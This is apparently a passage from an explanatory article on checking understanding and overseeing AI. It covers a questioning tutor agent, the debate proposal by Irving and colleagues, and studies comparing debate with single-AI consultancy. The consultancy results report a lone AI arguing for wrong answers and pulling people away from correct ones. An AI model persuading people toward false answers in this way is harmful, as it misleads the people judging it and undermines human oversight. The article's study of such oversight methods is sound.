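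The student first commits to a prediction and explains it in everyday words. One question is whether anything is pushing you forward as you stand on a bus moving at a steady speed. If the student correctly answers "no", the agent quotes her explanation and asks what would happen if the floor were as slippery as ice. In one simulated conversation, the student said she would stay where she was, because nothing was slowing her down. In another, the student gave an equally good first answer but then decided that the floor must have been pulling her along, which Cho calls a "cave".

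The agent records one of four outcomes for each law:

| | Keeps the idea | Changes the idea |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | Held | Caved |
| First answer wrong | Misconception survived | Self-corrected |

A test that records only the first answer can't distinguish students who keep their answer under questioning from those who abandon it. The agent is supposed to change only one thing at a time so that the outcomes can be interpreted. It also questions right and wrong answers in the same form, so that a student can't tell from the questioning whether her answer was right.

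Keeping the agent's replies neutral was difficult. When Cho gave it a list of praise phrases it must not use, it praised students more. Cho replaced the list with the principle that a reply to a correct answer must be indistinguishable from a reply to a wrong one. After that change, none of the agent's 16 replies in a test designed to draw praise contained any.

Cho tried eight versions in more than 40 runs with scripted students. In the last two versions, a strong student typically scored the full six points, while one who gave correct answers and then backed down scored three. A student who pasted in answers from a textbook or chatbot scored four points on an early version. After Cho added questions that test wrong or incomplete answers against an awkward case, this student scored zero or one in four of six runs and three in the other two.

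No real student has used the agent. Cho wrote both the scripted students and the scoring rules, and the same family of models played both the agent and the students, so the results mainly show whether the agent follows its own rules. Nobody has compared its scores with those from an established physics test. Cho also leaves open whether real students would take any questioning as a sign that they were wrong.

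In the filter example, this kind of questioning would work best on engineers who have memorised answers. A coached engineer who sincerely believes that the filter drops only spam is harder to catch. She correctly predicts that it will keep a page of plain text. When the examiner turns the text into a table, she predicts with complete confidence that the filter will still keep the page, but the filter drops it. Her confidence isn't evidence of understanding, so the examiner can expose her mistake only by choosing a change that alters the filter's decision and checking her answer against the filter.

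### A rival AI in front of a judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the person acts as a judge instead of an examinee. Two AIs each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

One AI might claim that the filter drops only spam. The other replies, "It drops this audit report", and the engineer runs the filter on the report to see who is right. She doesn't have to read thousands of documents, because the rival AI has a reason to show her one that disproves the claim. Irving and colleagues expect a debate to stay short because the AIs follow a single line of argument down to a point the judge can check.

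Two recent studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, using Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often people were right before and after debate or consultancy.

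| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments and consultancy didn't, but people still made many mistakes. Carro and colleagues chose topics and participants so that about half the people started with a false general belief, which helps explain the low starting point. The final accuracy of 57.6% is only about eight points better than guessing. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

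Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues counted votes within groups and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards had no measurable benefit. Debate helped language models less consistently, although the stronger ones were more accurate than people to begin with. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

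The consultancy results suggest that learning from only one AI is risky. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who started with the right answer and then heard the AI argue against it ended up right only 49.3% of the time. An engineer who reads only the explainer's account is in a similar position.

### Judging a claim and understanding a method

A judge can reach the right verdict without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues give the example of an amateur who can count the final score of a professional Go game to see who won, but can't evaluate the players' moves. They also describe a judge who checks one step of a long mathematical proof. If the two AIs agree on the definitions and dispute only whether a conclusion follows from them, the judge can settle the dispute by logic without knowing what the terms mean.

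Similarly, an engineer who sees the filter drop an audit report can correctly reject the claim that it drops only spam. She may still not know that tables are the reason, and she may expect the filter to keep school inspection reports. If the company only has to accept or reject this filter, her verdict may be enough. If she has to repair it, or decide whether it is still safe after the company retrains it, she needs to know why it dropped the report.

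Carro and colleagues came closest to testing whether people learn something from a debate that they can use elsewhere. Some participants read a debate on one topic and then answered a question on a related one. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the question might concern an accident in 2000. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because accuracy was similar (57.6%) on the topic actually debated, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of more than ten points either way.

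Even a clear success would not have shown that a debate can teach an engineer how a system works. Someone who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners once flew commercially can answer the question about the accident without knowing how the aircraft worked. The company could test whether a debate about the filter taught engineers how it works by asking them afterwards to predict the filter's decisions on types of document that neither AI had mentioned, and to say what they would change to make it keep the audit reports.
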